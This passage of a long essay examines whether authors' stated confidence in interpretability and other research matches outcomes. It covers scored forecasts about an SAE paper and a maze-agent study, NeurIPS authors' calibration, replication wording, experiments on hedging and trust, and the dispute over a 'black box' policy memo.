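The two groups also overlap. Nanda worked on both the clock post and the matrix paper that generalised it. The clock post became a conference paper, and the team that found the name-choosing circuit wrote a forum post about what they had learned. Sorting these results by where they ended up, instead of where they first appeared, would produce a different table.

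## Where stated confidence has been scored, did it match the outcomes?

Numerical forecasts recorded before the results are better evidence of foresight than phrases picked from an abstract afterwards. A few such forecasts exist in or near interpretability, but most are about what a paper would contain, what a team would conclude or whether reviewers would accept a submission. Studies of wording in social science papers come closer to testing whether claims hold up, because they compare the papers with later replication results.

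### Ten forecasts about one paper

In early May 2024, Stephen Casper gave probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might contain. The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out later that month, and Casper judged that it contained the first three but not the other seven. The full wording of his predictions is preserved on a play-money prediction market, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

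| What the paper would contain | Forecast | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging whether a feature's top examples make sense | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Changing behaviour by editing hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning through an SAE that beats standard methods | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
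| Evidence that a model run through its SAE does badly on unfamiliar inputs, and so may lose hidden abilities | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| The same for a fault that was not in the training data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Using an SAE to detect anomalies | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Adversarial training that perturbs SAE features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
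| Arbitrary edits, not chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| **Total** | **3.74 expected** | **3** | **0.2226** |

The Brier score, or average squared error, is 0.2226 / 10 ≈ 0.022. Someone who knew that three of the ten would happen, but not which three, could have given each a 30% probability and scored 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Casper did much better because he gave at least 80% to everything that happened and at most 25% to everything that didn't.

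The two groups were not very hard to tell apart, though. Casper explained in advance that the first three had all appeared in earlier interpretability research, whereas most of the others required SAEs to do something new or to beat an established method. A forecaster who assumed that the lab would do only what others had done before would have received a perfect score of zero.

Casper used a different score, giving the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and −*p* for each thing it didn't. The total is the observed number minus the expected number, 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. He meant this as a grade for the paper, which he thought had fallen short of expectations. The score can't be used to grade a forecaster, because someone who said 30% every time would get zero without distinguishing between the items.

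Casper also marked his own forecasts, and at least one decision was debatable. His sixth forecast was about finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, and he had added that this would be useful only if it could compete with screening the training data. When he marked the forecast, he treated that comment as a requirement. A reader asked whether the paper's steering experiments should count as a practical task, and Casper replied that Anthropic had not compared them with other methods. If he had marked this forecast as a success, his Brier score would have worsened from 0.022 to 0.072.

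Ten items are also too few to show whether Casper was calibrated. If his probabilities were exactly right and the items were independent, his expected score would be about 0.10. He scored better than that, which might suggest he was too cautious, but a calibrated forecaster with the same probabilities would get every item on the right side of 50% about one time in four. By his own account, Casper had also made wrong predictions about interpretability before, so this batch may not be typical.

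Even a long record of forecasts like these would provide little evidence about findings. Casper's 99% forecast, which came true, was that people would judge whether features made sense. He did not forecast that this would be a good test of an SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues later found that partly random SAEs do almost as well on a similar test. When Casper made eight more forecasts about the next big SAE paper, a member of Google DeepMind's team pointed out that a lab with one good result might publish it alone, so the outcome would depend on how the lab divided its work into papers. The team member recommended forecasts with a fixed date instead.

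Traders in the Manifold market bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of Casper's ten items on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet by 26 May 2025. It resolved to "no" after its creator presumed they hadn't and invited objections. It would have resolved the same way whether researchers had achieved three items or seven.

### Guessing what a maze network had learned

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) collected forecasts on more detailed questions before his team published its results on the cheese-seeking maze agent in March 2023, such as how likely the team was to conclude that the network planned towards a single goal. Three commenters said 0.5%, 10% and 10%. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), the team inferred that the network had several goals, which activate in different situations. The three forecasts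 have an average Brier score of 0.007. A fourth commenter said 80%, possibly after the results were out, and including that forecast raises the average to 0.165.

These commenters were forecasting the team's conclusion, and the team had a stake in that conclusion. Turner was testing "shard theory", the idea that trained agents acquire many context-dependent goals, and had chosen the project with that theory in mind. At least one forecaster had talked to the team about its results before forecasting.

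The best material for scoring is a list of ten statements of the form "the agent is more likely to take the cheese when X is closer to Y." One commenter gave a probability for every statement. Below, the "fork" is the square where the agent must choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner, and the "corner area" is the five-by-five region where the cheese always appeared in training.

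| The agent takes the cheese more often when... | Forecast | True in the combined analysis? | True when tested alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cheese is closer to the fork, in a straight line | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| the cheese is closer to the fork, in steps | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| the cheese is closer to the top-right square, in a straight line | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| the cheese is closer to the top-right square, in steps | 92% | No | Yes |
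| the cheese is closer to the corner area, in a straight line | 80% | No | Yes |
| the cheese is closer to the corner area, in steps | 82% | No | Yes |
| the fork is closer to the top-right square, in a straight line | 35% | No | No |
| the fork is closer to the top-right square, in steps | 32% | No | No |
| the fork is closer to the corner area, in a straight line | 40% | No | No |
| the fork is closer to the corner area, in steps | 40% | No | No |
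| **Brier score** | | **0.29** | **0.08** |

The commenter's probabilities add up to 6.34, so the commenter expected about six of the statements to be true. When the team analyzed all the distances together, only three were. By that standard the commenter was badly overconfident and would have scored better by saying 50% every time. But when the team tested each distance alone in a follow-up, all six distances that involved the cheese helped to predict the agent's choice, in the expected direction, and the four that didn't were no help. By this standard six statements were true, and every probability was on the right side of 50%.

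The question was about each distance "controlling for the other factors on the list", which favours the harsher reading. But several of the distances measure nearly the same thing, so a combined analysis may drop one that matters because another carries the same information. The commenter added a kind of status note, saying they were very uncertain about these predictions and didn't believe their intuitions were good. That note was about right on the harsher reading and too modest on the other.

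Other forecasts are just as hard to settle. One commenter was 75% confident that the team would find no easy edit to send the agent to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes. To count, an edit had to succeed at least 33% of the time while changing less than a tenth of the network's activity. When the commenter asked for the outcome, Turner guessed that changing 11 of 32,768 values worked about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but said he hadn't measured the rates. By those guesses, the forecast was wrong about the top left and right about the bottom right. Turner also said that the team didn't have answers to all its questions, and that he had included some of them to disguise what the team had found.

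After seeing that subtracting a "cheese vector" made the agent ignore cheese in a few mazes, Turner himself estimated a 60% chance that similar vectors could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March 2023, when some other vectors failed on the maze agent, and raised it to 65% five days later. In 2024, after Anthropic used a feature to make a version of Claude talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge, he wrote that he had been "extremely prescient".

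If the forecast counts as true, Turner's 60% scores 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.42 for the 35% he held for a few days. But it is unclear whether the forecast was true. Steering vectors can change a model's tone and topic, but later work found them unreliable, and tone is not the same as values. Turner also had a hunch that he could steer the agent by changing a single number inside the network, but he tried it before writing down a prediction, so the team's most striking result has no forecast to score.

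### Authors and their own papers

A much larger set of forecasts comes from people who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked them for the probability that each of their papers would be accepted, and told them that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The survey received 9,907 answers about 6,278 papers.

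Authors' median estimate of their chance of acceptance was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions. About half the estimates were 75% or higher, and more than 5% were 100%. Estimates of up to 35% were quite well calibrated. Above 35%, the estimates had no correlation with the actual acceptance rate, so an estimate of 90% did not indicate a better chance than one of 50%.

Brier scores ranged from 0.33 for authors senior enough to oversee reviewers to 0.44 for women, with men at 0.40. A forecaster who gave every paper a 25% chance would score 0.1875. Authors would have done much better by predicting the acceptance rate they had just read in the survey for every paper.

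They were better at comparing their own papers. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher 66% of the time. Rankings based on the stated probabilities were right about as often. This suggests that an author's confidence can help show which of their results is stronger, even when the stated probabilities are far too high.

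The survey has some weaknesses. It received only 26.7% of the possible answers, although papers from authors who answered had about the usual acceptance rate (27%). Rastogi and colleagues promised confidentiality, but authors who feared a leak to reviewers or co-authors might have exaggerated. Respondents also didn't have to bet on their answers.

Acceptance is also a poor measure of whether a paper's claims hold up. Reviewers judge novelty and importance as well as correctness, and they do it before other researchers have had much chance to test the work. In 2021, NeurIPS took four months from the submission deadline to the final decision, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). When authors compared two of their own papers, in 7.4% of cases they thought reviewers were more likely to accept the one they themselves considered the smaller contribution.

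The decisions are noisy too. The organisers gave 10% of the submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. Committees accepting papers at random at the usual rate would have disagreed on 38%. If each committee accepted about a quarter of its papers, it would have rejected nearly half of those that the other accepted. Even an author who judged a paper's quality perfectly couldn't have predicted such decisions reliably. A correct forecast of acceptance might also have been a poor guide to whether the paper's claims would survive. For example, the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted both of the conflicting explanations of the card-shuffling network, and later researchers reinterpreted both.

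### Wording and replication in the social sciences

Social scientists have repeated enough experiments to compare the wording of papers with whether their results replicated. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* (Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, 2024) covers 299 preregistered replications, in which the replicators fixed their plans in advance. Most were in psychology and 24 were in economics. Of the 299, 42% succeeded, which usually meant finding a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

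The researchers first predicted the outcomes from facts about each study (such as its topic, sample size, effect size and *p* value), its authors and the replication project, and then added the text. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen study that replicated above one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

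| Information the model used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Facts about the study | 0.696 |
| Text describing the study | 0.703 |
| Both, with extra measures of writing style | 0.725 |

The text alone was about as useful as the facts alone, but adding it to the facts improved the AUC by only 0.03, which means the model would put about three more of every 100 pairs of studies in the right order. The researchers repeated the analysis with 10,000 random training and test splits, and adding the text helped in 70% of them. Adding only the abstract brought no improvement. The gain was much larger, from 0.673 to 0.820, when they trained the model on articles from before 2012 and tested it on later ones, but this was a single test on 63 studies.

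Herzenstein and colleagues then looked at which kinds of words were associated with replication, controlling for the facts about each study. A positive coefficient means that studies with more words of that kind replicated more often. The last column shows how much a one-unit rise in the measure multiplies the odds of replication.

| Kind of wording | Examples | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds multiplied by |
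|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | "each", "more", "average" | 0.467 (0.170) | 1.60 |
| Certainty | "all", "total", "accuracy" | 0.301 (0.149) | 1.35 |
| Future tense | "will", "may", "might" | −0.264 (0.157) | 0.77 |
| Revealing | "showed", "revealed" | −0.298 (0.160) | 0.74 |
| Abstract language | An index of vague wording | −0.414 (0.189) | 0.66 |
| Positive emotion | "strong", "support", "important" | −0.425 (0.180) | 0.65 |

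The researchers conclude that replicable studies are more confident and detailed, and that authors reveal a hunch about their results through their choice of words. The claim about confidence is uncertain, because words such as "all" and "accuracy" may simply describe a procedure precisely, and words used to promote a result, such as "strong" and "showed", went with failure. Hyland's boosters would probably include some words that went with replication and some that went with failure. Hedges such as "may" also went with failure, as expected if authors hedge when they have doubts, but the evidence for the future-tense and revealing words doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold. Seven word measures did meet it, but the researchers tested about 60 measures, so around three should have done so by chance.

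The comparison most relevant to status notes is the smallest, covering six articles that each contained both a study that replicated and one that didn't. Of the 26 measures of wording that differed noticeably between the two kinds of study, 20 differed in the same direction as in the full data. This is some evidence that authors write differently about their stronger and weaker results. But the studies that replicated also had larger effects and lower *p* values, which the authors could see when they wrote. The six articles were also part of the full data, so the two analyses aren't independent.

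Herzenstein and colleagues built on a 2020 paper by Yang, Youyou and Uzzi, which used a study's text and statistics to predict whether it would replicate. Yang's team found that failed studies used more rare combinations of words. Readers couldn't see what that model was detecting, so Herzenstein's team also counted recognisable kinds of words. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions*, a paper on biomedical experiments, cites deep-learning methods that predicted 68% of outcomes correctly from the original article alone. For comparison, predicting failure for all 299 studies in Herzenstein's sample would have been right 58% of the time.

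In 2023, Youyou, Yang and Uzzi extended the approach, training a model on 388 replicated studies and using it to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, tried to repeat this work and found that some papers appeared more than once in the training data. Duplicates can make a model look better than it is, because it may be tested on a paper it has already seen. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos also found that the model's predictions tracked language style, which doesn't cause a study to replicate, so they argue that its estimates give a misleading picture of psychology.

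The second objection matters more for some uses than for others. A reader who only wants to know which papers to trust can use any clue that works, including style. But if one branch of psychology has a plainer style than another, a model that relies on style may rate that branch's findings as more replicable even when they aren't. Style would also stop working as a clue if authors learned which words made them look reliable. Herzenstein and colleagues controlled for topic and many other facts, which answers part of the objection. They also warn that their findings might change how people write.

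### What would have to hold in interpretability

The result would carry over only if authors had some sense of which of their claims are weak. In psychology, a researcher may remember that an effect appeared only after several attempts, or notice that the *p* value was barely low enough. Both card-shuffling papers described their accounts as complete, with no sign of doubt. DeepMind's researchers expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data and found the opposite. If authors don't know which claims are weak, a careful reading of their prose won't reveal it.

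Claims in the two fields would also have to fail in similar ways. A social-science replication usually fails because the effect doesn't appear again. Of the six interpretability claims from papers with a known history, four failed because someone found a better explanation for measurements that remained valid. An author could describe such measurements in confident, accurate detail and still misunderstand what they meant. Wording might therefore predict whether an experiment's numbers will replicate without predicting whether its explanation will last.

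The words would also have to mean the same thing in machine learning. Herzenstein's analysis counts "accuracy" as a certainty word, but in machine learning it names a standard measurement and appears in papers of every quality. The text would have to be the authors' own, because language models now add or remove qualifications depending on the prompt. A model trained on papers from before 2022 might mostly detect which newer papers had been written or edited with a chatbot. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions* warns that the known predictors of replication explain only a modest share of the variation and may not transfer between fields.

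Training a model on interpretability claims with known outcomes could test this directly. The test would need to use the description of each experiment, since abstracts added nothing in the social sciences, and to check whether the wording improved the model's predictions beyond obvious facts such as the number of networks tested. Herzenstein's team needed 299 outcomes to find an improvement of 0.03, but only 13 are available from the case histories of interpretability claims in posts and papers.

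## Do readers take the notes into account?

A note that accurately reports an author's doubts is useful only if readers trust a claim less when its author is less sure. Some critics suspect that notes can instead make readers trust a claim more.

### Klein's objection

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, the journalist Ezra Klein asked how readers react when an author puts "epistemic status, 60%" above 5,000 words of very aggressive argument. They might take the note as a warning to be careful, or they might decide that the author is "super rational and self-critical" and believe all of it. He gave Scott Alexander as an example but said many people write such notes.

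Klein objected more broadly to people giving probabilities without data. He thought many readers would find "1 in 30" more convincing than "a low but real chance", much as a chart makes an argument look more official. He had no evidence about readers beyond his experience as a journalist, and he phrased his point about status notes as a question.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one user quoted Klein and agreed that a bare confidence level can mislead. The user suggested that authors report how their confidence has changed, for example from 40% to 70% after an experiment, so readers can see how much weight the author gives the new evidence. Another user replied that authors should name the unknowns most likely to prove them wrong, which is close to an open-questions list. Neither had tested whether readers make better use of such notes. In a separate post, a forum author warned that writers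 who put a note at the top may wrongly believe they have included enough caveats, and advised them to repeat serious doubts in the body.

Another post on the forum, *Potential downsides of EA's epistemic norms (which overall seem great to me)*, connects status notes with experiments on misinformation. People often keep relying on information after someone has retracted it, even when they remember the retraction. In one study, a detailed advance warning about this effect reduced it but didn't eliminate it, and a general reminder that people don't always check facts did even less. The post concludes that status notes have some value but don't make it safe to publish unchecked claims. The comparison is loose, because a tentative research result is different from a retracted one.

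### Experiments on hedges and trust

Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *From Delays to Densities*, summarise older experiments in which hedges made an argument seem less sound and its author less credible. They also cite an exception, a 2008 study by Jakob Jensen in which people found descriptions of medical research more trustworthy when they included hedges. They suggest that the effect of hedging may depend on how much confidence readers think is reasonable.

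The studies also tested different kinds of hedge. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) distinguishes words such as "might" from statements of a study's limitations, such as a small sample. Jensen tested the second kind, which is closer to a status note. College students each read one of five news articles about cancer research, with many or few caveats, which came either from the scientist who did the research or from an unaffiliated one. When the caveats came from the scientist who did the research, students rated both that scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy, and rated their expertise about the same. When other researchers later repeated the experiment in shopping malls with four articles, the caveats improved ratings of the journalist but not of the scientist.

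Studies of single hedging words have mostly found neutral results. Gretton and Mastroianni cite several in which words like "might" did not affect trust in people making claims about cancer, vaccines or masks. In a 2008 study by Durik and colleagues, colloquial hedges such as "sort of" gave a worse impression of the communicator, but only to people with lower scores for scientific reasoning. Professional hedges such as "may" did not have this effect.

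Numbers may also affect readers differently from words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the true figure could be "somewhat higher or lower".

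| Average rating | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

People who saw the range noticed the uncertainty, but their trust did not fall significantly. This was sensible, because the unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate. The verbal statement did not give the size of the uncertainty, and it lowered trust in the number by about a full point. It also slightly lowered trust in the writers, but this effect did not recur in the second experiment.

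The second experiment tested whether people respond to the amount of uncertainty. The researchers halved or doubled the unemployment range, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". These changes made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. People trusted the number slightly more with the smallest uncertainty than with the original (4.06 against 3.75), but trust with the largest uncertainty didn't differ significantly from either. The researchers suggested that people couldn't tell whether a range was wide without more context, though they noted that this doesn't explain the results for words.

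This result is more worrying for status notes than the loss of trust. If readers of interpretability posts react the same way, "slightly unsure" and "very unsure" will have about the same effect on them, and they will gain little from an author who can tell strong claims from weak ones.

Other studies give some support to Klein's suspicion:

- People relied more on someone else's estimate, for example of the calories in a food, when it came as a narrow range than when it came as a single number or a wide range.
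- In a 2021 study by Steijaert and colleagues, which Gretton and Mastroianni cite, scientists who admitted uncertainty gained trust because people were less likely to suspect them of bias.
- Stokes and colleagues cite experiments in which moderately confident arguments were more persuasive than very confident ones.

But the evidence is mixed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. In another study, people trusted a scientist less for saying that an estimate of how many people get long COVID was "of limited significance", although their ratings of the scientist's integrity and competence didn't change.

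Admitting doubt may also help preserve trust if a claim later fails. Batteux and colleagues told some people that the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines was uncertain and gave others a more certain message. When both groups then learned that the vaccines worked less well than first stated, trust in the government representative generally fell, but it fell less among those who had heard about the uncertainty. An honest epistemic status note might likewise limit the loss of trust in an interpretability author whose claim fails.

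Most of these studies measured trust, which is a poor proxy for how well people use the information. Stokes and colleagues asked people to make decisions using uncertain temperature forecasts presented as speech, text or charts. People trusted speech the most, though it sometimes led them to take risks. Those who read text made fairly rational decisions but were less confident in them.

No known experiment has tested a status note on a technical post. One could show researchers the same post with a note stating 60% confidence, a note stating 90% confidence, or no note, and ask how likely the main claim is to hold up. If the 60% note raised the average answer, Klein would be right. If both notes lowered it by the same amount, readers would be treating any note as a general warning. The participants would have to be people who read such posts, because most of the existing evidence comes from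 students and the general public.

### How doubt gets lost in retelling

Many people learn about a result from someone else's summary, which may leave out the author's doubts. *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (Chen, Song and Heo, 2017) reports a 2001 finding by Horn that scientists often omit hedges when they paraphrase a claim from another paper. It also notes that a citation can work as a hedge, because it shifts responsibility to the original author. This may be one reason scientists drop other hedges. "Our results suggest that this feature may contribute to refusals" can become "this feature contributes to refusals", followed by a reference, and later "the refusal feature".

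Summaries of research on hedging can lose detail too. Stokes and colleagues cite Durik's study as finding that arguments without hedges are more likely to persuade people. Gretton and Mastroianni report that the reaction depended on the type of hedge and the type of reader, which Stokes and colleagues leave out of their sentence.

A status note is probably even easier to lose than a hedge. Someone copying a sentence has to delete a "may" to make the claim stronger, but leaves out the note at the top of the post by not copying it.

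Journalists also cut caveats. *Simplifying Science* (Jensen, 2007) says that news coverage routinely leaves out the limitations of research, and *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research* (Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues) makes the same point. But Communication Currents, a magazine about communication research, describes a study in which nearly two-thirds of cancer news contained some uncertainty. Both can be true, since an article may report conflicting advice about cancer without mentioning the weaknesses of any particular study.

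Readers now also learn about papers through AI systems, which may have access only to the abstract if the full text is behind a paywall. Thelwall tested whether this could make the systems overconfident by giving full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. It returned all three ratings for 14,149 articles.

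In six of the eight journals, the ratings were lowest for the discussion, where authors usually explain their doubts. The highest ratings were sometimes for the abstract and sometimes for the conclusion. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same. An AI system that read only abstracts might therefore treat many findings as more certain than the authors did.

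Thelwall did not test this last step. Thelwall always gave the model the whole article and never asked it to answer a user's question from the abstract alone. The study covers only one model and one publisher, and no interpretability journals. Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones, because the aim was to learn how an AI system reads the text.

Joshi and colleagues found that interpretability abstracts overstate claims about as often as the rest of a paper. Their measure ignored hedges, so this finding doesn't contradict Thelwall.

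### The "black box" memo

In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent the US President a statement about AI policy. It said that advocates of AI safety often describe AI models as a "black box", but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm later repeated this claim in written evidence to the UK Parliament. Interpretability researchers pointed out that the claim was false.

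The statement became part of a dispute about *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024. On the day the paper came out, Stephen Casper published the post in which he graded his forecasts about it. He praised the experiments but accused Anthropic of overselling them. One of his examples was the headline claim "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". He called it a motte-and-bailey, a claim that people hear in a strong sense but that the people making it can defend in a weaker one. The strong sense might be that SAEs make large models understandable, and the weak one that some of the features they find make sense to people.

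Casper also argued that the way Anthropic and its employees presented their work had consequences outside the field, and that it seemed to have led to the "black box" claim in the policy memo. He was starting to wonder whether "safety washing", or looking safe to the public and governments, explained the company's interpretability research better than practical safety work did.

A commenter who agreed with most of the post called the point about the memo unfair. The paper listed its limitations, including that it was unclear whether the team's measures captured "the fundamental thing we care about". Chris Olah had also told *The New York Times* that many challenges remained. The commenter thought Anthropic overstated the usefulness of interpretability but blamed the investors for the error in the memo. Another commenter went further and said the investors' firm was lying to governments and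 had not been misled by hype.

Casper replied that these points were "basically fair" and that Olah's team did a good job of saying what remained to be done. But he still thought it was worth asking where the misconception had come from, and he expected that headlines like the one about SAEs contributed to it. He suggested that researchers "write defensively" so that their statements would be harder for hostile readers to misuse. He admitted that this was an annoying request and might not be worth it.

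The dates weaken Casper's example. The firm made its claim in 2023, so a paper from May 2024 can't have caused it. Publicity for Anthropic's earlier work, including the announcement that called the next obstacle "engineering rather than science", could have influenced the firm. But the firm didn't specify in the memo which advances it meant, and Casper gave no evidence of a link.

The memo's supporters later made statements that favour the commenters' view. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, the programmer John Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the statement he had signed and that the claim was "clearly incorrect". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had made the same claim to the US Senate and also admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. Neel Nanda said that almost any machine-learning researcher should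 have known it was false. A longer list of limitations would not have helped someone who signed a statement without checking it.

Casper's advice makes more sense for readers who are hurried but honest. Olah mentioned the remaining challenges to the newspaper, then boasted that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". A reporter short of space could easily keep only the boast. Anthropic could have made its headline harder to misread by writing that SAEs find some interpretable features in a large model and probably miss most of them. Anyone repeating the claim without the doubt would then have had to cut the sentence in half. But too many such qualifications make a text harder to read, as Liao and colleagues' small group of readers found with GPT-6-astra's cautious rewrites. Authors would do best to save them for the few sentences that others are likely to quote.
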